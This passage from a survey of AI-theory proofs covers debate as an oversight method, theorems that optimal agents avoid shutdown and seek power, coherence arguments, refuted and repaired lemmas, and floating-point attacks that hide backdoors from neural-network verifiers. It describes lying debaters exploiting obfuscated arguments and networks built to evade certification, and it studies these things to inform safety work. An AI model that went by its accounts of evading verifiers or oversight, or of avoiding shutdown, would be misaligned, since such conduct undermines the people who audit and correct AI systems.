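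So we can't learn the assumed error in unfamiliar situations by testing on familiar ones. Nayebi says the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of data coverage and generalisation. That is a fair description, but nobody has solved the problem.

### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could debate a question too complicated for a person to judge directly, with a person deciding who won. Their theory assumed the honest debater could do unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption. If a computation takes $T$ steps, some of which call for human judgement, the honest debater needs only about $T \log T$ steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant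 however long the computation is.

The simplest version of debate repeatedly halves a computation. One debater says what state the computation was in halfway through. The other, who has done the same computation, says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half. Twenty halvings reduce a million steps to one, which a person checks.

The theorem needs a computation to halve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it a key limitation that the debaters must be able to write out reasoning, possibly very long, that people could have judged by careful analysis. The theorem also treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box whose answers define what is correct. If every expert would overlook the same flaw in a contract, a debate can approve the contract without violating the theorem. (The authors also checked their main theorem, for judgements with an element of chance, in Lean.)

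A debater often can't write out a whole argument, so it splits a claim into subclaims and defends whichever one the opponent attacks. A liar can exploit this. Suppose $x$ is the product of two huge primes. The liar claims that $x$ is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. A fast test shows both debaters that $x$ isn't prime, so they know that one of the subclaims is false. But to say which one, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments with debate.

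*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the honest debater's job. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and gains only if the direction is right. If the estimator can't find the flaw among ten subclaims, it can give each a 10% chance of being false, and a prover who also can't find the flaw has no reliable way to gain.

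But an honest prover may now lose. Suppose an argument needs all ten of its subclaims, and all ten are true. An estimator can give each one a 1% chance of being false and rule out any two being false at once. Each estimate is nearly right, yet the estimator gives the conclusion a 10% chance of being false.

The theorem therefore assumes stability, which limits how much an argument magnifies such errors. If no subclaim's probability is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the conclusion's can be off by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. The argument above has $\rho = 10$. An argument whose conclusion needs only two of three pieces of evidence has $\rho = 1.5$. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$ after $d$ levels of splitting. For ten levels, that is about $1/86$ when $\rho = 1.5$, but $10^{-11}$ when $\rho = 10$, which is far too small to train on.

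In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the original definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. That definition limited how far off each probability could be, given the answers to the earlier subclaims. With three pieces of evidence and errors of 1%, a majority would be wrong at most about 0.03% of the time. The revised definition limits only the overall error in each probability, so the errors can coincide and a majority can be wrong up to 1.5% of the time. The first version required $\rho$ to be one half. Under the revised definition, $\rho$ can't be below 1 for any argument that depends on its subclaims, because the estimator can make all the subclaims fail together.

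The debate paper stresses that a lying prover gains nothing from instability, so the assumption affects whether debate is useful rather than whether it is safe. But it also suggests making arguments stable by voting over many pieces of evidence, which requires the pieces to be independent. According to the paper, safety then depends on this independence, which the protocol doesn't check. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* develops this worry, though its author says that nobody who works on debate has checked the argument. Two safety checks trained on similar examples have the same problem, since they may fail on the same inputs.

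Applying the theorem to training also assumes that ordinary training finds a good estimator, which still has to be shown. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one, but the construction uses the true answers, which nobody has. The paper says that nobody can run it. The paper's limit on the estimator's size also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

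There is little evidence on that. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report problems in what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol with language models, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Others are looking for protocols that use only one AI system, as in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).

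### Theorems about seeking power

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, probably contains the theorem people cite most often as evidence that AI is dangerous. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it reach any of three other final states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these three states and shutdown in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the best state requires the agent to stay on, so a patient agent that acts optimally avoids shutdown in three quarters of the assignments.

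By the general theorem, if the options available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the first action is at least as good for most reward functions, where "most" means most of the ways to shuffle any given rewards among the states. The paper defines power, roughly, as how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals, so keeping more options open usually means more power.

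The proof is correct, but like Yao's count of safe policies, it doesn't show which of the cases it counts are likely to result from training. Developers might, for example, reward a system for shutting down when asked. The theorem also assumes an agent that acts optimally for its reward function, and trained systems rarely do. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this and cautioned that they hadn't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

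The philosopher David Thorstad also argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that a theorem supports the case for catastrophe only if it shows that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. An agent that walks into a corridor with three doors rather than a cupboard has sought power in the formal sense, but far less than it would need to take over the world.

Turner has become one of the theorem's critics. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that reward changes a system during training without necessarily making reward its goal. He later wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper so that people would stop using optimal policies to predict what training produces. His complaint was about how the theorem, which is correct, was interpreted.

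Researchers have tried to close the gap. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with the weaker condition that changing a system's parameters can redirect it towards other outcomes. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) considered an agent that learns some goal consistent with its training rewards, and proved under simplifying assumptions that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to the real worry. But many goals fit the same training rewards, and how likely the agent is to avoid shutdown depends on which of them training tends to produce, which is another question about inductive bias.

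### The dispute about coherence theorems

Some arguments that AI is dangerous start by claiming that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximises expected utility, the average value of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have supported this claim with "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent that doesn't act this way will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own standards than another available strategy.

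Elliott Thornley argued in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that nobody has proved that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The most commonly cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem isn't about dominated strategies, so you need a separate argument that violating an axiom leads to one. Thornley thinks this argument fails for completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

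Suppose you can't choose between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and adding 100 euros to the Paris offer doesn't help you decide. If you were indifferent between the jobs, the extra money would make you choose Paris. You therefore lack a preference between them, with or without the money. Now someone offers to swap your Paris job with the extra 100 euros for the Rome job, and you accept. Then they offer to swap the Rome job for the Paris job without the extra money, and you accept that too. You end up with the Paris job you started with, but without the 100 euros.

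Thornley answers that you can remember what you gave up. If you never accept anything worse than an option you have already turned down, you will refuse the second swap and avoid being exploited, even though your preferences are still incomplete. The coherence argument depends on the lemma that agents with incomplete preferences don't follow such a rule, and the cited theorems don't prove it.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences still have a reason to complete them. Suppose you have no fixed rate at which you would trade money for free time, so you refuse every trade that leaves you with less of either. You will be offered either three hours for 10 euros or 30 euros for one hour, with equal probability. You gain nothing if you refuse whichever offer you get, but if you decide beforehand to accept it, you gain 10 euros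 and one hour on average.

No exchange rate could justify refusing both offers, because you would have to value an hour at less than 3.33 euros and also at more than 30. So an agent that plans ahead and avoids dominated plans will act, in this case, as if it had an exchange rate. This is a good argument, but it also assumes that the agent judges a gamble by its averages and settles on a plan before it learns which offer it will get. Even then, the agent may act as if it had a different exchange rate in the next problem.

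Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley with a rule for choosing among whole plans, and proves that an agent who follows it avoids dominated plans without completing its preferences. As Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018, any behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches, can be described as maximising the utility of the agent's entire history. Defenders of coherence could describe Petersen's agent this way too, but the description can't show that an agent is dangerous.

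## Lemmas in AI theory that were refuted and then repaired

A single counterexample shows that a lemma is false, whereas people can argue for years about whether an assumption is reasonable. In each of these four cases, someone found a counterexample, and researchers then had to work out how much of the conclusion they could keep.

### The Adam optimiser

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, is one of the most popular ways to do this. It moves each parameter downhill and divides the step by the typical size of recent slopes. In a simplified form, if the slope at step $t$ is $g_t$, Adam computes

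$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt t}\,\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

The full method also averages the slopes themselves, with a setting called $\beta_1$.

Kingma and Ba claimed that for convex losses (straight or bowl-shaped ones), Adam's regret after $T$ steps would grow no faster than $\sqrt T$, so its average regret per step would shrink to zero. Regret is Adam's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameter value $x^*$.

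Write $w_t$ for $\sqrt{v_t}$ divided by the step size $\alpha/\sqrt t$. Part of the proof bounds a sum of terms of the form

$$(x_t - x^*)^2\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

If no two allowed values of $x$ are more than $D$ apart, the proof can replace each squared distance with $D^2$, and the sum simplifies to $D^2 w_T$. This works only if $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is never negative, because multiplying a negative number by a larger one makes the result smaller. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) pointed out in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, first presented in 2018, that the difference can be negative for Adam. When small slopes follow a large one, $v_t$ drops and so does $w_t$.

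Their counterexample has one parameter $x$ between −1 and 1, and the losses repeat every three steps. With their constant $C$ set to 3, the losses are $3x$, $-x$ and $-x$. These add up to $x$, so the best value is −1. Take $\beta_1 = 0$, $\beta_2 = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and start at $x = 1$:

| Step | Slope | $v_t$ | Move | New $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.1 | −0.527 | 0.473 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.71 | +0.270 | 0.743 |
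| 3 | −1 | 1.071 | +0.279 | 1 (1.022, cut back to the limit) |

Adam ends the cycle where it started, at the worst available point, and does the same in every later cycle. Only the large slope moves it in the right direction, but Adam divides that slope by a much larger number than it uses for the two small slopes. The average regret therefore approaches two thirds per step instead of zero.

The inequality fails at the second step, where $w_t$ falls from 5.69 to 3.70, a change of −1.99. The true squared distance from −1 is 2.17, which gives a term of −4.3. The proof replaces this term with $4 \times (-1.99)$, or about −8.0, which is less than −4.3 and so can't be an upper bound.

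Because Adam is usually run with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, not $\beta_2 = 0.1$, Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed pair with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, Adam fails on some convex problem. At the usual values, their proof requires a slope of about 43,000 that appears once every 43,000 steps, which is a strange problem. They also tested Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.99$ on a milder problem, in which a slope of 1,010 appeared once every 101 steps, and Adam again moved to the wrong end of the allowed range.

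"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" replaces Adam with AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest $v_t$ so far. In the example, the divisor stays at $\sqrt{8.1}$ and the iterate moves from 1 to 0.473, 0.597 and then 0.699, so it ends the cycle closer to −1 than it started.

The proof for AMSGrad also had an error, which Tran and Le (2019) reported in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*. The theorem lets $\beta_1$ shrink during training, and the proof replaced each $1/(1-\beta_{1,t})$ with its largest value, $1/(1-\beta_1)$. This gives a valid upper bound only if the amount that the factor multiplies is never negative. That amount is the decrease in squared distance to $x^*$ in one step, which is negative whenever AMSGrad moves away from $x^*$. In the paper's numerical example, it is −0.00088 at the second step, where the true factor is 1.0009 but the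 proof used 10.

The proof by Reddi and colleagues, meant to fix Adam's, contained the same kind of mistake. They replaced a factor with its largest value without checking the sign of the term it multiplies. Tran and Le also found this mistake in Kingma and Ba's proof and in three later papers by other people. They posted their paper on 7 April 2019, and 12 days later Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof, which proves the same theorem with a slightly worse constant.

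In the 2018 result, the problem is chosen after Adam's settings are fixed, and Adam fails to converge on it. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) and its successor, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), start with the problem instead and argue that unmodified Adam converges if its settings suit that problem. Both results can be true, and the later result is closer to what engineers do, since they tune the settings for each problem. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026), Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad.

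### The sparse vector technique

Differential privacy is a guarantee about what someone can learn about you from statistics on a database that includes you. A randomised procedure $M$ has it at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two databases $A$ and $B$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(A) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(B) \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing your record can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely. Procedures achieve this by adding random noise. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) explains that the guarantee weakens by a factor of roughly $\sqrt k$ after $k$ answers.

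The sparse vector technique avoids much of this privacy loss when you only want to know which of many counts exceed a threshold. It adds noise to the threshold once and fresh noise to each count, then answers "yes" or "no" depending on whether the noisy count exceeds the noisy threshold. It stops after a fixed number $c$ of "yes" answers. The "no" answers don't add to the privacy loss, however many there are.

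The proof compares two databases that differ in one record. Changing one record raises any count by at most 1. If the noisy threshold is also 1 higher, every "no" is at least as likely as before, so one shift of the threshold is enough for all of them. But raising the threshold makes a "yes" less likely, so the noise on the counts has to mask each "yes" separately. There must therefore be a limit $c$ on the number of "yes" answers, and the noise on the counts must grow with $c$.

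Lyu, Su and Li checked the published variants of the sparse vector technique in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (2016) and found that most were not private. Four of them broke different parts of the argument. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019), which calls the handwritten proof "notoriously tricky", used software to verify a correct version.

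A 2014 method by Ben Stoddard, Yan Chen and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, meant for machine learning, added noise to the threshold but not to the counts, and had no limit on "yes" answers. Raising the threshold gives a bound for the "no" answers, and lowering it gives one for the "yes" answers. The error is to combine these bounds, because one threshold can't move both ways. Suppose the threshold is 100 and changing your record turns counts of 100 and 101 into 101 and 100. The first database can produce "no, yes" if the noisy threshold falls between 100 and 101. The second can't, because the noisy threshold would have to be both above 101 and no higher than 100. Anyone who sees "no, yes" therefore knows for certain which database is real.

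In 2015, Rui Chen and colleagues added noise to the counts but also set no limit on the number of yes answers. Their proof again fails at the step that assumes yes answers add no privacy loss, and the loss can grow without bound.

Jaewoo Lee and Chris Clifton's 2014 version did stop after $c$ yes answers, but the noise on the counts didn't grow with $c$. Each yes therefore adds $1.5\varepsilon$ to the privacy loss and the threshold adds $0.25\varepsilon$, so the real guarantee is $(1+6c)\varepsilon/4$. For $c = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing one person's record could make an output up to about 1,850 times as likely, rather than 1.105 times.

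Aaron Roth's 2011 lecture notes had a subtler mistake. The procedure published the noisy count instead of "yes". If it publishes 100.3, readers know that the noisy threshold was at most 100.3. The proof for the "no" answers has to raise a threshold of 100 to 101, which the published number rules out, so those answers now add to the privacy loss. The fix is to publish the count with fresh noise and account for its privacy loss separately.

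Lyu and colleagues' version splits $\varepsilon$ in half, allocating one half to the threshold and the other to $c$ yes answers, with noise of scale $4c/\varepsilon$ on each count. Chen and Machanavajjhala had already reported the problem with their own method in 2015, a year after publishing it, while the error in the lecture notes had been there for about five years.

### Universal prediction

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s describes an ideal predictor, $M$, for sequences of bits. $M$ is a weighted mixture of all the predictors a program can approximate from below, with more weight on simpler ones. It is universal, meaning it gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any predictor in the mixture gives it. Solomonoff proved that if the bits come from a source with computable probabilities, $M$'s predictions converge to the true ones with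 probability one.

Solomonoff's theorem establishes convergence with probability one, which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. In the 1997 edition of their standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi made the stronger claim that convergence holds on every individual sequence that is random in Per Martin-Löf's sense, meaning that it passes every statistical test a program could carry out. Their claim needs a lemma that every exception fails some such test. The lemma doesn't follow from Solomonoff's theorem, because each infinite sequence of coin flips has probability zero, including the random ones, so a random sequence could be an exception.

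Marcus Hutter listed as an open problem in 2003 whether universal predictors converge to the true probabilities on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik (2004) answered part of the question in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* by showing that some universal predictors fail to converge on some random sequences.

A construction of this kind starts with fair coin flips, so the correct prediction is always 50%. Each infinite sequence of bits can be read as a binary fraction between 0 and 1. Let $A$ be the smallest sequence for which $M$ gives the first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, for every $n$. Any sequence that meets this bound is provably random, but a program can still approximate $A$ from below. As the program's estimates of $M$ rise, more sequences exceed the bound and drop out, and the smallest one left moves up.

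Let $N$ be a predictor that spreads its probability evenly over the numbers below $A$. If the next bit of $A$ is 0, any number with the same beginning but a 1 next is above $A$, so $N$ predicts 0 with certainty. A mixture of 10% $M$ and 90% $N$ is still universal, because it contains $M$. Wherever the next two bits of $A$ are 01, the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 69%. A random sequence contains 01 infinitely often, so the mixture's predictions never settle at 50%.

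Hutter and Muchnik also built a narrower mixture, which admits only predictors that are nearly proper probability distributions, and proved that it converges on every random sequence, but this mixture is not universal. They returned to the subject in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007). Their counterexample left open whether a better choice of weights would make the original claim true. In 2013, Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that no universal mixture converges on every random sequence. These results do not affect Solomonoff's own theorem.

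### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell study natural latents, variables meant to capture the concepts that different minds would settle on even if they model the world differently. One requirement is redundancy. A variable $\Lambda$ is redundant over two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ if either observation alone gives as much information about $\Lambda$ as both together.

Real cases satisfy this only approximately, so they needed a measure of error. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

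$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is large when things that happen under $P$ are very improbable under $Q$. Here $P$ is the true joint distribution, and $Q$ is what you get by predicting $\Lambda$ from only one of the observations.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) claimed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that you can replace $\Lambda$ with a new version $\Lambda'$ drawn using only $X_2$. By construction, $X_1$ then adds nothing to what $X_2$ tells you about $\Lambda'$. The lemma was that $X_2$ still adds almost nothing to what $X_1$ tells you about $\Lambda'$, with an error of at most $9\varepsilon$ if both original errors were at most $\varepsilon$.

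Two gauges and a rare fault make a small counterexample. The second gauge reads high one time in a million. When it does, the first reads high 99% of the time, and otherwise the first always reads normal. The fault occurs one time in a thousand when both read high, and never otherwise. The first gauge alone then tells you everything the pair does, and the second nearly everything. Now draw new faults using only the second gauge. One in a hundred of them will occur while the first gauge reads normal, and somebody watching only that gauge would have put the chance of a fault at about one in $10^{11}$. The KL divergence penalises such surprises heavily, and the new error is about 18 times the larger of the old ones. If the second gauge reads high only once in $10^{12}$, it is about 32 times, and there is no upper limit. (The theorem also required every combination to have a positive probability,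 but adding minute probabilities hardly changes these numbers.)

The proof had three steps. The first replaced $\Lambda$ most of the time with a constant, which shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it would be enough to prove the bound for tiny errors. The second said that tiny KL divergences are approximately twice the squared Hellinger distance,

$$H^2(P,Q) = \sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2.$$

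The third used ordinary geometry. Three short distances in a row add up to at most three times the length, and squaring gives 9.

The second step is still false after the first. The approximation holds only when the ratio of $P(x)$ to $Q(x)$ is close to 1, and shrinking both by the same factor does not change that ratio. If $P$ gives a rare outcome 100 times the probability that $Q$ does, the KL divergence is about 2.2 times the supposed approximation, however rare the outcome is. At a ratio of 10,000, it is about 4.2 times.

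Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the error about two months after publication, while trying to tighten the bound. They had gone through the proof and felt sure of every step, so when their program reported a violation, one of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the program before doubting the theorem. Their counterexample, checked with more exact arithmetic, broke the bound with a ratio above 10. In the discussion under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell said that they had also seen similar numerical counterexamples and had attributed them to numerical error. The plot in their original post showed a worst case of about $8\varepsilon$, which seemed to support the theorem.

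On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a replacement in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The new measure compares each distribution with their average:

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{KL}\!\left(P\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}\!\left(Q\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right).$$

It can never exceed $\ln 2$, because the average gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution does. Its square root also obeys the triangle inequality, so the geometric argument works directly. If you resample from $X_2$, and predicting $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone or $X_2$ alone had errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the new error is at most

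$$\left(2\sqrt{\varepsilon_2} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_1}\right)^2.$$

When the two errors are equal, this is 9 times their common value, the same factor as before. In the gauge example the error only doubles. The new theorem also covers mediation, the other requirement for a natural latent, under which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$. But a small Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't imply a small KL divergence, and Lorell wrote that they still wanted a better reason for choosing one measure over the other.

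The false lemma had also supported a larger theorem, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Under this theorem, if a natural latent exists, there is one of similar quality that the observations determine exactly. Wentworth and Lorell had announced it on 22 August 2025 as the basis for nearly all their later work on the subject. After the counterexample, they estimated a greater than 80% chance of a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory.

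Numerical work was more encouraging this time. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reported that, in one family of distributions, the best exactly determined latent never seemed to have more than twice the error of the best latent of any kind. *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which Lorell published in August 2026, gives a proof written with help from AI models and checked by the proof assistant Lean. The proof uses KL divergence and guarantees a factor of 1,771, which commenters soon reported reducing to 96.

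### How much survived

The larger theorem about natural latents was proved again in its original terms, but with a much worse constant, and AMSGrad's bound needed only a small correction. The other conclusions changed more. Adam needs settings suited to the problem or a different update rule. The sparse vector technique needs a limit on yes answers and enough noise for that many. Convergence on every random sequence holds only for a narrower class of predictors, and resampling preserves redundancy only under a different measure of error.

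Experiments gave some warning in two cases. Reddi and colleagues mention that people had already seen Adam fail to converge, for example on tasks with many possible outputs, but it worked so well elsewhere that few people rechecked the proof. With natural latents, both pairs of researchers saw violations and at first attributed them to rounding errors. That was reasonable, since such errors are common when probabilities are this small, and exact arithmetic was an easy way to check.

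Researchers usually test methods like the sparse vector technique for accuracy. Those tests would not have exposed the broken variants, which were more accurate because they added too little noise. Finding the error would have required looking specifically for a privacy violation, with two databases and an output chosen to tell them apart. No experiment could have tested the universal prediction lemma, because $M$ isn't computable and the bad sequences have probability zero.

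People found all four errors by re-examining published proofs. An error in the low-degree test used to prove MIP\* = RE, a theorem about quantum computing, was found the same way. We can't infer from these cases how many errors remain undiscovered.

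## Guarantees tested against running software

A correct proof can still give false assurance about a program, because the running program may not compute the function in the proof. Researchers have tested this on neural-network verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a network's answer is stable.

An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Changing an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, can make the classifier pick a different class. The changed image is then called an adversarial example. A verifier takes one image and a distance, say 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and tries to prove that no adversarial example lies within that distance. One way is to find the original class's smallest lead over the other classes on any image in range. If this lead is above zero, every image in range gets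 the same class. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an image that has an adversarial example within the given distance, and complete if it can settle every case.

The proof treats the network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The key lemma is that the two agree closely enough for the lead never to change sign. In double precision, a standard 64-bit format, a computer gets

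$$(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16} = 0, \qquad (10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1.$$

In exact arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ and $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ both equal 1. In double-precision arithmetic, the first gives 0, because neighbouring floating-point numbers just above $2^{53}$, or about $9 \times 10^{15}$, are 2 apart, and the computer rounds $10^{16} + 1$ to $10^{16}$. Each layer of a network adds up many products, and different software and chips add them in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

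### Certified images that changed class

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked a complete verifier called MIPVerify. They trained small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify only just certified it, and had the verifier find an image within the allowed range where the correct label's lead was almost zero. They then nudged that image's pixels at random, by up to 0.0000002 at a time, and kept the nudges that reduced the lead.

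They tried this on 32 images from each collection, with five ways of running the network in the software library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. They found one in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds more, and in 50 of the 256 cases that used the other four methods.

The dimmed images were chosen to be as close to failure as possible. CROWN, a verifier that is incomplete because it uses rougher bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. Those bounds left a margin larger than the rounding errors.

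That margin doesn't help if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built one with a unit that should only just stay off for every image in range. CROWN proved that it stays off, but rounding switched it on. Further layers can then multiply the unit's tiny output by ten million so the final scores look normal. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also built networks that are much less robust than a complete verifier calculates. They used the same method to hide a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a network misbehave. Changing the weights very slightly disables their attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

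Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered test images. For each image, they found an adversarial example, measured its distance from the original, and tested whether a verifier would certify the image as robust at exactly that distance. For an ordinary network trained on MNIST, the verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, about 16%.

These violations can be tiny. An attack on a simpler, linear classifier found an adversarial example at a distance of 333.6087764918924, just inside the certified distance of 333.6087764918925. The measured distance may have been rounded down. When Jin and colleagues required a strict upper bound on the distance, their best success rate against linear classifiers of this kind fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. An error in the thirteenth decimal place matters little unless someone has designed the network to magnify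 it, in which case it could matter a lot.

All of these failures refute the certificates as applied to the programs, but not the theorem that a positive smallest lead guarantees a stable answer. The verifiers rounded too, so in many cases the certificate may have been wrong even about the mathematical network.

### Adding in a different order

Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors by calculating with intervals, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up so that the exact value is always inside. These verifiers are sound for the mathematical network, but the deployed program doesn't compute the exact value.

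In slides about a verification research project, the German tyre company Continental (2026) illustrates the problem with a network that has to add $2^{53}$, 1 and 1. A verifier that starts with the two ones gets exactly $2^{53} + 2$, so its interval contains only that number. A program that adds from left to right loses each 1 to rounding and gets $2^{53}$, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had added in the same order as the program, its interval would have been from $2^{53}$ to $2^{53} + 4$, which contains both answers.

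Researchers at the University of Szeged turned this into an attack in 2025. They built networks that detect the precision or order of arithmetic operations and swap their output classes only in a particular environment. They proved that such networks mislead every sound verifier they knew of. A company could therefore certify a network in good faith, install it on a different chip, and trigger behaviour that the certificate ruled out.

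Verifiers were still vulnerable in early 2026. In slides dated February, Continental announced an algorithm that handles changes in the order of addition, and two verifiers that use it. It claimed that only this approach can bound the effect of these backdoors, but the work was still unpublished. Other researchers test verifiers on cases with known answers. SoundnessBench plants hidden counterexamples in cases that a sound verifier must not certify, and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses cases already known to be robust. Such tests can expose a faulty verifier, but passing them doesn't prove that a verifier is sound.

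### What the repairs cost

The simplest fix for rounding errors is to verify a distance of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nobody has shown that the errors are smaller than the 0.00001 margin. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers with inputs in the billions for which the certified distance was wrong by as much as 1,000.

Exact arithmetic would work, but the verifier and the deployed network would both have to use it. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered exact networks and expected an exact verifier to be too slow.

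Interval arithmetic is more practical. When Jin and colleagues used it to calculate the certified distances of random linear classifiers, their attack stopped working completely. For a larger network, the verifier also has to account for rounding in the deployed program, so the certificate applies to only one implementation. Switching to the Winograd method or to a chip with lower precision would require redoing the analysis.

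Another repair is to design the network so that rounding errors can't accumulate. Suppose every weight and every value passed between layers is a multiple of 1/16. Their products, and sums of those products, are then multiples of 1/256. If the rounding error in each sum is always below 1/512, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer, whatever order the computer added the terms in. The developer has to accept coarser weights and values, and in 2020 researchers knew less about training these networks to be robust.

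### Certificates from added noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. The program adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes a vote. If the noise has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a class wins with probability at least $p$, a theorem guarantees that the same class wins for every image within a distance of

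$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a proportion $p$ of its area. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $r$ is about 1.16. The theorem works because noisy copies of two nearby images look much alike, so no network can vote very differently on them.

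On a computer, noisy copies of nearby images can be easy to tell apart. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give a classifier for a single pixel $x$ that takes one line of code. It answers 1 if

$$(x - a) + a = x,$$

with $a = 210/255$, and 0 otherwise. On paper, the answer is always 1. In floating-point arithmetic, a number made by adding noise to $a$ passes the test almost every time, but noise added to 0 passes only about 46% of the time. The last few digits reveal where the noise was centred.

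With 100,000 noisy copies, the standard method certifies that the answer at $a$ is stable out to a distance of 1.26. But the pixel value 0 is only 0.82 away, and the vote goes to class 0 there. Ilya Mironov exploited a similar leak in 2012 to attack differential privacy, whose guarantees also depend on random noise.

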